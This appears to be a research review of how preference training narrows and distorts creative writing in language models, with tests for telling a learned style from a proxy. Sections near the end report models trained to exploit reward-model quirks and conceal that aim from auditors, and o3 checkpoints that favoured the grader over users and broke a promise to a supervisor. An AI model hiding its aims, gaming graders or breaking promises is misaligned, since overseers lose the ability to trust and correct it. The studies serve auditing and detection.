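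They suspect that the later stages of training cause the repetition, because the share of stories with one of the words rises from 3.0% in the supervised fine-tuning data to 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. But they counted only the preferred response in each preference pair. DPO trains the model on the contrast between the two responses, so if the name Elias appears just as often in the rejected stories, the pairs don't teach the model to favour it. Counting the words in both responses would show whether the preference data reward them.

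The prompts matter too, because many of the post-training stories answer specific requests, often for fan fiction about existing characters. A model can learn to answer those requests and still have only a few examples of what to write when the prompt is just "Write a story". The average over all the training stories may therefore understate how common Elias is in the examples most like the test. The researchers saw similar behaviour with more complex prompts but did not measure it in this study.

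They guess that models learn to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, both of which are common in the post-training stories, and settle on the harmless stories that remain, such as those about lighthouse keepers. They leave this for future work, and confirming it would require a training experiment. The training data of the other three models are not public, so any common source is also a guess.

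*Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (Hamilton, 2024) analyzed 4,374 stories by OpenAI models. The stories by gpt-3.5-turbo were more generic and repetitive than those by earlier models that also had preference training, and they did not seem to change when the prompt asked for a different author's style. A strong default story can therefore interfere with a requested style.

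### What happens when the favourite names are banned

Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, measured the repetition of names in 44,782 stories by 20 models in four languages. Their measure is the probability that two characters picked at random from a model's stories share a name:

repetition = Σ c_i(c_i − 1) / (N(N − 1)),

where N is the number of named characters and c_i is how many of them have name i. If three of ten characters are called Elias and the other seven all have different names, the result is 3 × 2 / (10 × 9), or 6.7%. The models averaged 7.3% with no attempt to prevent repetition.

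Asking the models to avoid clichéd names didn't help. Banning each model's 20 most common names worked better, but the models started repeating other names. One Gemma model used "Hemlock" 44 times. The banned names' contribution to the total fell from 7.0 percentage points to 0.2, while that of all other names rose to 1.4. Mozo Quesada and colleagues stress this shift to other names and say that lists do not remove the problem, but by their figures the ban removed more than three quarters of the repetition. The ban also made the names less natural. In the English stories, the share of characters whose first names appear in American birth records fell from 52.2% to 20.2%.

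The same displacement occurred after preference training. Another group had trained a version of Gemma to avoid a list of overused names and phrases. It used the listed names less, but others became common in their place. A reward that penalises particular words may have the same weakness, because it discourages those words without making the model's other choices more varied.

The most effective method in the study involved no training. The model first writes a story with placeholders for the names, then suggests five sets of names with a probability for each. A program counts the names used and picks a set whose names have rarely been used. This reduced repetition to 0.4% but used 3.3 times as many tokens as usual. Three annotators, including one study author, judged the names more natural than the ordinary ones in six of eight comparisons and called four more ties, which is too few to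 be conclusive. The method changes only the names, so plots, such as those about lighthouse keepers, can still repeat.

### Which stage of training narrows the writing

In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) followed one 32-billion-parameter OLMo model through training to find out when the narrowing happens. They had four versions of the model each continue the openings of 3,353 human stories, most of them from *The New Yorker* and the rest from a writing workshop and a public website. The four versions were the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, the model after DPO, and the final model after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

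The table shows two measures for the *New Yorker* stories. The first is how unevenly a story moves from topic to topic. It is high when a story stays on one topic and then jumps to another, and low when each sentence shifts the topic by about the same amount. The second is how much style varies between stories, measured with StyleDistance embeddings.

| Measure | Human | Base | After fine-tuning | After DPO | Final |
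|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of topic shifts | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Variation in style (human = 1) | 1.00 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

Most of the drop in stylistic variation came with supervised fine-tuning, but the drop is hard to interpret. The base model's style varied six times as much as the human authors', so some narrowing was an improvement. The base model also received only the opening, while the later versions received an instruction to continue it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning can raise or lower a model's variety to bring it closer to that of the target texts.

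Preference training seems to account for more of the lost variety when the texts compared share the same opening. Li and colleagues had each version of the model continue every opening five times. The variation in style among those five texts fell to 83% of the base model's level after fine-tuning, and to around 40% after DPO. The final training stage changed it little. The researchers acknowledge that the experiment shows when the variation fell but not which data or rewards caused it to fall.

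The emotional range also narrowed. A classifier labelled about 20% of the sentences in the human continuations as expressing conflict, compared with 47% for the base model and 7.5% for the final one. Neutral sentences made up 29% of the human texts and 45% of the final model's. Text from three other model families also expressed less conflict, surprise and curiosity after post-training, although the study compared only their first and last versions.

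The results also matter for style adherence, because a good continuation should keep the style of its opening. In the human texts, the largest difference in style between any two of the three sources was 0.61 on the study's scale. In the final model's continuations it was 0.01, so the model continued magazine fiction and amateur stories in almost the same voice. No readers took part in the study, so it is unknown how flat these continuations would seem to them.

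### Do raters and judges prefer familiar text?

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, blame the people who provide the preferences. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process. If raters do this when they compare texts, a reward model that learns their preferences perfectly will still favour conventional writing. The researchers call this typicality bias and write the reward as

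r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log πref(y|x).

Here r_true is how good the response really is, and α is how much raters favour responses that the reference model, usually a base model, finds probable. Putting this reward into the exact solution for training with a KL penalty gives

π(y|x) ∝ πref(y|x)^γ · e^(r_true/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

When several responses are equally good, only the first factor separates them. Suppose the reference model chooses three equally good plots 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. With α at 0.2 and β at 0.1, γ is 3, and the trained model chooses them 78%, 17% and 5% of the time. Creative writing is especially prone to this narrowing because many different stories can answer the same prompt equally well.

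To test whether the bias exists, Zhang and colleagues used 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset of rated chatbot answers. The two responses in each pair had the same correctness rating, so correctness could not explain any difference in overall helpfulness. Raters tended to prefer the response to which a base model assigned a higher probability. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, and both results are very unlikely to be due to chance.

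However, those values can't go directly into the formula for γ, because the test used the average log-probability per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. For a response of 200 tokens, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of about 0.003 on the total. With β at 0.1, γ is then about 1.03 rather than 6.7, which would hardly narrow the output. The bias in HelpSteer may be real but too weak to cause mode collapse in this way, unless the KL penalty is also very weak.

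AI judges now supply many preferences, so it matters whether they share the bias. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through each stage of training and found that post-training changes how models write far more than what they prefer as judges. When scored by a model from the other family, Zephyr's stories were about 24% less surprising per token after post-training, and OLMo-2's were 7% to 9% less. Almost all of the change occurred during supervised fine-tuning rather than DPO.

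To test the models as judges, the researchers had each version choose the better story in 200 pairs written by the other model family. The best estimates are that training raised the probability of choosing the more predictable story by less than one percentage point. But the study used only ten writing prompts, so a rise of about five points is still possible for the pairs that differed most.

This is evidence against a feedback loop in which post-training makes a model prefer predictable writing and the model then passes on that preference when used as a judge. It does not refute Zhang and colleagues, whose claim is about human raters. A preference that existed before post-training would also narrow the output, even if training never strengthened it, but the judges had no consistent preference of that kind. OLMo-2 slightly favoured predictable stories before any post-training, while most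 of the estimates for Zephyr were in the opposite direction. Other judges may differ. The AI judge in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* favoured machine-written stories, and its scores differed from people's on all 11 aspects of creativity in the study.

People can prefer familiar text because it makes more sense. The September study tried and failed to create pairs of stories that differed in predictability but not in quality. Making the model's word choices more random produced less predictable stories, but one of them showed a river on a map and then said that the river hadn't existed for centuries. When the study's two authors read eight pairs blind, they thought the more predictable story was better in six of them. HelpSteer's raters may have had equally good reasons for preferring familiar text, because the test controlled for correctness but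 not for clarity or coherence.

Typicality bias also poorly explains which words models repeat. It should push a model towards what is already common, but the name Elara is almost absent from novels and rare in web fiction. In English, Spanish and German, none of the five most common names in the stories that Mozo Quesada and colleagues collected was among the five most popular names in the birth records. The bias could still amplify a name that had become common during supervised fine-tuning. Goblins fit the theory even less, because the reward in that case favoured an unusual image. The bias is a reasonable partial explanation for why outputs become more alike, but each habit needs its own investigation.

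Zhang and colleagues also propose a remedy that requires no training, in which the user asks for five responses with their probabilities instead of one. When asked directly for a story about a bear, a model began three stories with an old bear ambling through a forest or the morning mist. With the new prompt, one story was about a bear called Bernard who worked as a tax accountant in Seattle. Across poems, stories and jokes, the method made the outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse, so the trained models had kept much of their range. More capable models benefited more, which may be why a similar request had no effect in the September study. When asked for a story it considered improbable, the small Zephyr model wrote melodramas no less predictable than its usual stories.

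### Training that rewards difference

Other researchers have changed the training itself. *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) introduced diversified DPO, which multiplies the ordinary DPO loss for each preference pair by a weight.

The weight depends on how much the winner differs from the other responses to the same prompt, measured by the average distance between its embedding and theirs. These distances are shifted and scaled so that the lowest weight for each prompt is 0 and the average is 1. Suppose three stories answer one prompt and their average distances are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. Subtracting 0.2 from each and rescaling gives weights of 0, 0.6 and 2.4. The model learns four times as much from a win by the most unusual story as from a win by the middle one, and nothing from a win by the most typical. Only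 the winner's distance affects the weight, so a story that loses isn't rewarded for being unusual.

Chung and colleagues trained two small models on stories from r/WritingPrompts, using readers' votes to determine which stories were preferred. The training rewarded general quality and variety, not a requested style. They measured variety as differences between stories in meaning, in style (with Style-Embedding) or in both. Stories from the best model, based on Llama-3.1-8B, were almost as varied in meaning as the human stories and slightly less varied in style. A reward model trained on the votes scored their quality close to that of stories from the best commercial models.

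The loss in quality was usually small. Two of the six diversified DPO models scored lower on quality than ordinary DPO, and the other four did as well or better. Quality fell more clearly when the data had at most four stories per prompt, probably because more of the pairs then had a weight of 0 and so had no effect on training. Setting a minimum weight of 0.1 restored the quality but reduced variety somewhat.

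Five of the researchers also compared sets of four stories without knowing which model had written them. The table shows how often they chose each side. The remaining cases were undecided.

| Comparison | Better best story | More varied set |
|---|---|---|
| Diversified DPO against GPT-4o | 68% to 24% | 100% to 0% |
| Diversified DPO against ordinary DPO | 50% to 34% | 62% to 26% |

The diversified model and the ordinary DPO model showed no statistically significant difference in quality, and the evaluators barely agreed on which was more varied. They also read summaries rather than full stories, so they couldn't judge style. In one example, the prompt quoted someone comforting a frightened new king. GPT-4o wrote four stories about self-doubt after a promotion or coronation. The diversified model's four stories included one about a couple sheltering from a storm and one about a child who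 discovers that the family hunts sea spirits. These are more varied, but judging by the summaries, they have little to do with the prompt.

When a prompt requests a style, it matters a great deal whether the distance between responses is measured by meaning or by style. Someone who asks for ten entries from a ship's log wants them to describe different days in the same clipped manner. Rewarding variety in meaning could help the entries differ in content, while rewarding variety in style could make some of them stop sounding like a ship's log. Diversified DPO can reward either kind of variety, but Chung and colleagues did not test it with prompts that specify a style.

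Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, extended the idea to several aspects of creativity. Their weight for each pair is

λd · diversity + λn · novelty + λs · surprise + λq · quality,

with all four scores for the winner scaled from 0 to 1. Diversity is again the distance from other responses to the prompt. Novelty compares how far apart in meaning the words in the response are with the same figure for those other responses. Surprise is how improbable a separate language model finds the text, and quality is a reward model's score. If a winner scores 0.6, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 and every λ is 1, its pair gets a weight of 2.0. Without the quality term, the weight is 1.2.

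Fixed formulas don't depend on an AI judge to decide which text is more creative, and such judges can be unreliable. In the September study, every post-trained judge failed a basic test when asked that question, and one preferred a story's words in scrambled order to the story itself 87% of the time. But scrambled text would also score high on surprise. Creative Preference Optimization guards against this by applying the scores only to winners that people had already rated as more creative.

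Those ratings came from psychological tests of creativity, such as finishing a sentence or finding new uses for an object. The researchers trained two small models on 42,058 pairs of answers. Most versions produced more novel, diverse and surprising texts than ordinary DPO. Adding the quality term raised quality but reduced the gain in whichever other aspect the training targeted. In 320 blind comparisons on sentence completion, people preferred the version without the quality term to every baseline, including GPT-4o. The version with all four terms did slightly worse.

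How much quality is lost with this variety depends on the test. The supervised model had the lowest quality on the researchers' own test, but on NoveltyBench, a separate benchmark, it had higher quality than the models trained for creativity, though they were much more novel. The researchers' test may have favoured the policies because its reward model was trained on the same kind of data. Ismayilzada and colleagues also noticed that the creative models were more likely to write unsafe or toxic text even when the prompt didn't ask for it. The training data included tests of malevolent creativity, which may partly explain this.

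In *CreativeInstruct*, Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026) fine-tune a model, without preference pairs, to insert special markers in its own text. After each marker, the model writes more freely, more like a base model. Annotators rated its stories more creative than those of the ordinary post-trained models in 70.3% of cases, and the researchers report no loss of quality. Like the two DPO methods, this method aims at creativity in general, and no one has tested whether it can vary a story without losing a requested voice.

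## How can one tell a learned style from a learned proxy?

A model's style score rises whether it has learned the requested style or a proxy for it. To tell the two apart, researchers need cases in which one is present without the other. The six tests below run roughly from weakest to strongest: comparing outputs of equal length, using a new judge, changing the topic or genre, asking for the opposite style, removing the style request, and editing one feature of a text and nothing else. Researchers have often used the last test to study reward models, but hardly ever to study training for a prose style.

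### Scoring the same outputs differently

The simplest test is to compare outputs of the same length from the model before and after preference training. When there are too few matching outputs, a researcher can fit a regression instead:

style score = a + b · (1 for the trained model, 0 for the starting model) + c · length.

Here b is the trained model's advantage at equal length. If its stories score 0.20 higher overall but b is only 0.03, most of the gain is associated with length, which suggests that the model learned a proxy. If b is close to 0.20, length does not explain the gain. But the test does not check for other markers, such as flattery or a confident tone, which *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) identifies as the features most likely to be entangled with a length correction. The test can also be too strict. A ship's log is supposed to be brief, so adjusting for length also removes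 some of its style.

A better check is to score the outputs with a judge that was not used in training. If the gain appears only on the judge that supplied the reward, the policy has probably learned something peculiar to that judge. If it also appears on a judge with different training data, that is less likely, though both judges may share a bias. For example, all five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested gave higher scores to text typical of one Qwen model.

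Judges can also have opposite biases. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, includes a small test in which the Skywork reward model penalised formatting and confident wording while ArmoRM rewarded both. The test used two pairs of texts for each feature, so it is only an illustration. A policy that gained reward from ArmoRM by adding headings could lose reward under Skywork, and this disagreement would show that the policy had learned a proxy.

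### Changing the request

Changing the topic or genre tests whether the style depends on familiar material. A model trained to write like Jane Austen might score well because its stories contain country houses. If it still scores well on a story about a lorry depot, it has probably learned something about how Austen writes, but if its score drops sharply, it may have learned her subjects instead. A good result does not rule out every proxy, because a habit such as writing short sentences can carry over to any topic. A change of genre is harder to interpret, because a novelist's letters may differ in style from the novels.

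Asking for the opposite style tests whether the model follows the request. After training a model for irony, a researcher can ask it for an ironic description of a harbour and then a sincere one. The sincere description should contain less irony and fewer of the markers that go with it. If it contains as many goblins as the ironic one, the model has learned to add goblins whichever style is requested. But a model could pass this test by writing short sentences when asked for irony and long ones when asked for sincerity, with no irony in either. The researcher therefore has to score the irony separately from the marker.

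The researcher can also remove the style request and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged. The outputs should then resemble the starting model's outputs for the same prompt. In the goblin case, this comparison showed that the habit had spread beyond the "Nerdy" style. The test can show that training changed the model's default style, but not whether the model also learned the requested style. It also makes little sense for a model that developers deliberately trained to write in only one style.

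Both prompt tests work best when the training data gave the model an incentive to separate a style from its marker. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) examined a similar problem in reinforcement learning for AI agents that can call external tools. The agents learned to call a tool in response to a superficial cue in the prompt, whether or not the task needed it. This shortcut largely disappeared when the cue matched the task less than about 80% of the time. Rewarding the agents for using tools only when necessary also removed it. No one has shown that the same threshold holds for writing, but if it does, a few long-winded examples of irony among the preferred texts might be enough to stop a model from treating short sentences as irony.

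### Editing one feature at a time

The strongest test uses four versions of a text, with the style and the suspected marker each present or absent. In an invented example, a reward model scores descriptions of a harbour for irony, and the suspected marker is short sentences.

| | Short sentences | One long sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Ironic | "The brochure promised sunrise at six. It came at nine. A bin lorry came too." **0.9** | "The sunrise that the brochure had promised for six arrived at nine, accompanied by a bin lorry." **0.5** |
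| Sincere | "The sun rose at six. It lit the boats. Gulls sat on the rail." **0.8** | "The sun rose at six and lit the boats while gulls sat on the rail." **0.4** |

Short sentences add 0.4 to the score whether the text is ironic (0.9 − 0.5) or sincere (0.8 − 0.4). Irony adds 0.1 whether the sentences are short (0.9 − 0.8) or long (0.5 − 0.4). The reward model therefore responds mostly to the marker, short sentences. With a KL penalty weight β of 0.1, the ideal policy would multiply the odds of short sentences by e^4, or about 55, and the odds of irony by e, or about 2.7.

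Ordinary data can hide this. Suppose a collection contains 45 texts with both features, 45 with neither, five with only irony and five with only short sentences. The ironic texts average 0.86 and the sincere ones 0.44, so irony appears to add 0.42, more than four times its real effect. Most of that difference comes from the short sentences that usually accompany irony.

Reporting all four scores is also useful because the effects may not simply add up. If the short ironic version scored 0.6 instead of 0.9, short sentences would add 0.4 to a sincere text but only 0.1 to an ironic one, and the average effect of 0.25 would describe neither case.

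A large style effect and a small marker effect would be good evidence that the reward model recognises irony. They would not show what the policy has learned from the reward model, or whether markers that the researcher did not edit also affect the reward. To test the policy, the researcher can calculate how much training has changed the probability of each of the same four texts. If training has raised the probability of both short versions but not of the long ironic one, the policy has probably learned the marker.

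The researcher still has to decide which markers to edit. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a program that searches labelled texts for surface features that predict the label. The program found the effects of length and formatting in a benchmark of human preferences without any instruction to look for them. In one part of the benchmark, nine of the ten strongest features were measures such as length thresholds and numbers of list items, rather than particular words. In another part, which covered precise instructions, none of 95 candidate features was significant. There may have been no surface marker, or there may have been one that the program could not describe.

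### Rewrites that change too much

Researchers have used edits of this kind mainly to study reward models for general quality. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) used pairs of answers in which one had more of a single feature, such as length, list formatting or jargon. Reward models and AI judges chose the more structured answer 89.5% of the time and the wordier one 60.1% of the time. People may like structure too, so the researchers also compared these choices with people's. For both vagueness and jargon, the models' choices differed from people's more than half the time.

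*DynaCF* (2026) measures how easily a reward model's preference changes when the preferred answer is edited. A program neutralises that answer's formatting, wordiness or tone and leaves the rejected answer unchanged. If the two answers originally score 1.2 and 0.4 and the preferred one scores 0.3 after the edit, the margin falls from 0.8 to −0.1 and the preference flips. For general quality, the flip suggests that the reward model relied on presentation. But the flip could be correct if the prompt requested a style. For example, if the prompt asks for an ironic tone and the edit removes the irony, the preference ought to flip.

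All such tests depend on the quality of the edits, and an edit can easily change more than the intended trait. In the harbour example, the ironic versions contain a bin lorry and the sincere ones contain gulls, so irony is not the only difference between them. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this kind of error matters and proposed a way to correct it.

One experiment added typing errors only to film reviews that started with a vowel. A reward model should penalize the errors, but the first letter shouldn't affect the score. GPT-4o then rewrote each review with instructions to change only whether it started with a vowel, but it also corrected the typing errors. One review scored −7.6 with its errors and −5.6 after the rewrite, so starting with a vowel appeared to lower the score by 2 points.

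The correction is to rewrite the text a second time, back to its original state, and compare the two rewrites. The second rewrite of this review started with a vowel again, but without the typing errors, and it also scored −5.6. The difference between the two rewrites was therefore 0, the right answer. Over the whole collection, the double rewrite kept giving an effect close to zero as the researchers added more typing errors, while the estimates from a single rewrite and from a simple comparison of averages became steadily less accurate.

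In a second test, the researchers used a sentiment classifier as the reward model and measured how it responded to length, which should hardly affect it. They selected reviews so that positive ones were increasingly likely to be long. The estimated effect of length became large with the simple comparison, drifted slightly with the single rewrite, and stayed near zero with the double rewrite.

Across several leading reward models and datasets, the double rewrite gave much smaller effects for length than the simple comparison did. Reber and colleagues conclude that "length bias" may be mostly an artefact of comparing long answers with short ones that also differ in other ways. One reward model, built to reduce the length bias of another, had improved less than it seemed to and may have begun to penalise complexity. A correlation between length and reward is therefore weak evidence of a bias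 by itself, but these results don't refute the training experiments of Singhal and colleagues, in which a reward for length alone did about as well as learned rewards.

The correction works only if accidental changes are equally likely in both directions and their effect on the reward doesn't depend on the feature under study. Corrected typing errors meet the first condition because GPT-4o fixes them whichever way it is rewriting. Changes to literary style may not meet it, because a model that makes a passage ironic may invent a bin lorry, while a model that makes it sincere may remove the joke without restoring the gulls. The two rewrites would then differ in content as well as style. A researcher can check for this as Reber and colleagues did, by deliberately linking an unrelated feature to the style in the test data and seeing whether the estimate changes. Someone should also read the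 rewrites, since no formula can confirm that a passage has become ironic.

### Audits of models with planted quirks

Editing works only when the researcher suspects a particular marker. Planted-quirk audits test whether investigators can find habits they don't know about. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit 52 invented quirks of reward models, then trained it to hide this and asked four teams to investigate. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) lists the quirks. Several are specific to a genre, such as supposed preferences for stories that introduce their characters in alphabetical order, recipes that contain chocolate, and poems followed by a few extra rhymes about the task. Not all the teams discovered what the model was doing, even after tens of hours of work.

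Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model with the open model Llama 3.3 70B. They first trained it on artificial documents that described the quirks as real. They then had it write six responses to each prompt and gave each response one point for every relevant quirk it exploited. A recipe with chocolate and "2.0 eggs", for example, would earn one point for the chocolate and one for the decimal place. They used the two highest-scoring responses and the two lowest to form preference pairs for DPO.

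The researchers left five quirks, including the one about poems, out of the preference pairs, but DPO still made the model exploit those five more often. Supervised fine-tuning on the high-scoring responses made it exploit them less often, although this may be because some of the examples ignored a quirk that could have applied. The DPO result suggests that the model had learned to do whatever it believed reward models like, in addition to the habits in its training pairs. Testing only for the markers found in the training data would miss some of what such a model does.

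Once the model had learned to hide its aim, an automated interrogator got it to mention the quirks in almost no conversations, even when the interrogator knew what to ask about. In the original audit, having the model continue a third-person text about the assistant had exposed information about the quirks in 11.4% of attempts, but Sheshadri and colleagues found that this no longer worked. Looking inside the model was more promising. With a sparse autoencoder, they found one feature that was active where the model exploited various quirks, such as unnecessary decimals and film recommendations. But the feature also responded to ordinary technical text, and they did not test whether an auditor would have recognised its importance.

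AI auditors have had mixed success on the original model. In Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), an AI investigator found the hidden aim in 13% of attempts. It often failed because it fixated on an early idea. Pooling the findings of many investigators raised the success rate to 42%. The most useful tools were searching the training data and examining the model's internal activity. The developers had used this model while building the investigator, so the figures may be too optimistic. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave auditors plain-English descriptions of the model's internal activity. These auditors did better than those with other tools and could succeed without seeing the training data.

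Kocher and colleagues used a simpler method on the Llama version. They ran ordinary web text through the model before and after its special training and recorded which next tokens the training had boosted most at each position. The tokens that appeared most often on these lists were related to at least a third of the quirks, and included "chocolate" and "poetry". Colour words appeared when the text was Spanish or multilingual, which matched a quirk about answers in Spanish. Anyone checking a model trained to write stories or poems should therefore include text from those genres. The method is good for finding leads, but an auditor who sees "poetry" learns only to look at the poems, not that the model adds rhymes after them.

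A model trained only on preferences for a style may be harder to audit this way, because it has never read documents that describe its quirks. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI investigator on 56 models with other hidden behaviours, such as flattery. The best tool raised the investigator's overall success rate from 35.5% to 58.0%, but most of the gain came from models that had learned from documents. The tool helped much less with models that had learned from examples of the behaviour, which are closer to a style model's training data. On the other hand, a style model is not normally trained to conceal its behaviour, and a researcher can count the words in its stories.

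### The grader's wishes against the user's

Even a good set of prompts and edits can miss one proxy, the grader's approval. A model may write ironically because the user asked for irony, or because it expects the grader to reward irony. Both motives produce the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the user wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026) reports an experiment by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI that separated these motives by changing what models believed about the grader.

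The researchers generated two sets of artificial news articles, memos and other documents, thousands in all. In one set, OpenAI's automatic grader rewarded a compact way of building lists in Python, while users preferred a longer way with explicit loops. In the other set, the grader rewarded the loops and users preferred the compact form. The researchers trained one copy of a model on each set, gave both copies the same programming tasks, and counted how often each used the compact form. The documents described only what the grader rewarded and what users preferred, never what AI models did, so the copies could not imitate a behaviour they had read about.

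The researchers set the two sides against each other because changing only the grader's preference gave ambiguous results. A model that learns that the grader likes compact code may infer that users like it too. The measure is the gap

logit(rate when the grader wants the feature and users don't) − logit(rate when users want it and the grader doesn't), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference. If the model uses compact code 80% of the time in the first case and 40% in the second, the gap in log-odds is 1.39 − (−0.41), or about 1.8.

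To check the method, the researchers trained three models: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. In most cases, the method correctly identified whom the model had been trained to please. The main exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to the model's weak training and its existing preference for the grader.

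They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. On average over 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, leadership and a fictional European law. The increase was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others. In conflicts that did not involve the grader, the gap changed little.

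The effect extended beyond harmless choices. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, then finish a job that seemed to require it. The latest version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time when they said the reverse. For the earliest version, the figures were 40% and 24%. On the scale above, the gap grew from about 0.7 in the earliest version to 4.2 in the latest.

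This is strong evidence that beliefs about the grader influenced these models, but it comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in other ways. Højmark and colleagues had to revise the documents many times to get reliable results, so finding no gap in a new model would not prove that it ignores the grader.

The experiment tested only coding style, such as the choice between single and double quotation marks, and no one seems to have published a version for prose. Researchers could train one copy of a model on documents in which graders of fiction prefer one-sentence paragraphs and readers prefer long ones, train a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed, and ask both for stories. A large gap in paragraph length, in the direction the graders prefer, would show that the model was writing for the grader.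 Even without a gap, the model might not have learned the requested style, because a small model can pick up a habit of using short sentences without modeling a grader at all.

### A minimal test

A study that claims to have taught a model a style on request should at least do the following:

1. Before training, look for markers that separate the preferred texts from the rejected ones, and score four versions of some texts for each suspected marker. Use double rewrites if a language model makes the edits.
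2. Keep the test topics and reference texts out of training, since *SeenRef* showed that familiar references can inflate scores, and compare the trained model with the same model just before preference training.
3. Give the model each topic with the requested style, with the opposite style and with no style request. Score the style and count the markers separately.
4. Use a judge that had no part in the training, and compare outputs of similar length.
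5. Ask blinded readers which of two texts with the same content is closer to the requested style.

If a model has learned a style, its style score should rise on new topics when the prompt asks for that style, and readers should notice the difference. The score should fall when the prompt asks for the opposite. Markers of the style should be about as common as in real texts of that kind. If ironic travel writers average 15 words a sentence and the model averages six, it has learned to exaggerate short sentences, even if its irony is good.

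None of the style studies described so far appears to meet all five conditions. The GRPO study of four novelists lacked an independent judge, properly held-out references and human readers. The studies of ASTRAPOP and of Liu and May's method included human judges, but their main scores came from the same models that supplied the rewards. DITTO comes closer to meeting the conditions, but its published results don't separate style from markers such as length.

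Chakrabarty and colleagues have the best evidence from readers, but it doesn't concern preference training. OpenAI removed the style prompt only after mentions of goblins had spread, and it did not report whether the training had made the responses more playful.

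## Does correcting for length or formatting remove the problem?

Correcting for length or formatting usually makes a reward model depend less on that feature, but the language model trained with it may then exploit another feature or lose one that the requested style needs. In the clearest example, penalizing long answers shortened a language model's answers but also made it overconfident and less accurate. Nearly all of these studies are about improving chatbot answers in general, so they provide only indirect evidence about writing in requested styles.

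### Balancing the data and penalising length

The simplest correction is to drop preference pairs until longer and shorter texts win equally often. This assumes that the remaining pairs still show what makes a text good. They did in *LitBench*, where balanced pairs produced a more accurate reward model than a much larger unbalanced set. Singhal and colleagues had worse results with chatbot answers. On general questions, balancing cut their reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above guessing. On dialogue, accuracy fell by 6.9 points, while the correlation between reward and length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

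*Reward Bias Substitution*, which reviews these results, also describes a second attempt on the general questions, by another group. The reward model's accuracy fell by only 3.2 points, but the policy trained on it wrote 125 tokens on average, down from 198 before reinforcement learning. An AI judge preferred the policy's answers in 25% of comparisons and rejected them in 45%.

A length penalty leaves the data alone and changes the score:

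corrected reward = reward − α · length.

If the length penalty α is 0.001 points per character, a text of 2,000 characters loses 2 points and a text of 1,500 characters loses 1.5. The longer text ranks higher after the penalty only if its original score was more than 0.5 points higher. Using this penalty assumes that each extra character inflates the reward model's score by the same amount, whatever the user asked for.

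Length regression is more flexible. It estimates the typical reward for texts of each length and subtracts that from the score, so the correction can be large for short texts and small for long ones. But it assumes that real quality is unrelated to length. If longer answers are better on average, the regression also removes some of the reward they earned for quality.

### Editing the reward model itself

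Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, change the reward model's internal activity instead of adjusting its scores directly. Their method, CIRM, finds neurons whose activity rises or falls with one of five markers: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text, and words repeated from the prompt. Whenever the reward model scores a text, CIRM sets those neurons to their median activity over 500 sample comparisons, so their activity is the same whether the text has ten exclamation marks or none. This assumes that the neurons carry information about the markers and little else.

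Shinoda and colleagues compared CIRM with both length corrections on RM-Bench, a collection of answer pairs. The more elaborately presented answer is the better one in the easy pairs and the worse one in the hard pairs. The table gives the accuracy of two reward models, GRM and FsfairX.

| Correction | GRM, easy pairs | GRM, hard pairs | FsfairX, easy pairs | FsfairX, hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
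| None | 86.7% | 45.7% | 88.4% | 49.8% |
| Length penalty | 84.0% | 51.3% | 82.4% | 59.6% |
| Length regression | 69.5% | 67.0% | 59.6% | 80.1% |
| CIRM | 86.2% | 47.6% | 89.0% | 49.0% |

A reward model that ignored presentation would be about equally accurate whether the plainer or the more elaborate answer was right. Length regression nearly achieved this with GRM. With FsfairX it overcorrected and reversed the bias, leaving the reward model 20 points more accurate when the plainer answer was right. FsfairX's overall accuracy was 71.3% both before and after the correction, so the reversal doesn't show in that figure.

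CIRM seems to have left most of the bias in place, since it changed the results little on the hard pairs. Results on the easy pairs also held steady, which Shinoda and colleagues present as an advantage. In FsfairX, CIRM altered fewer than one neuron in a thousand.

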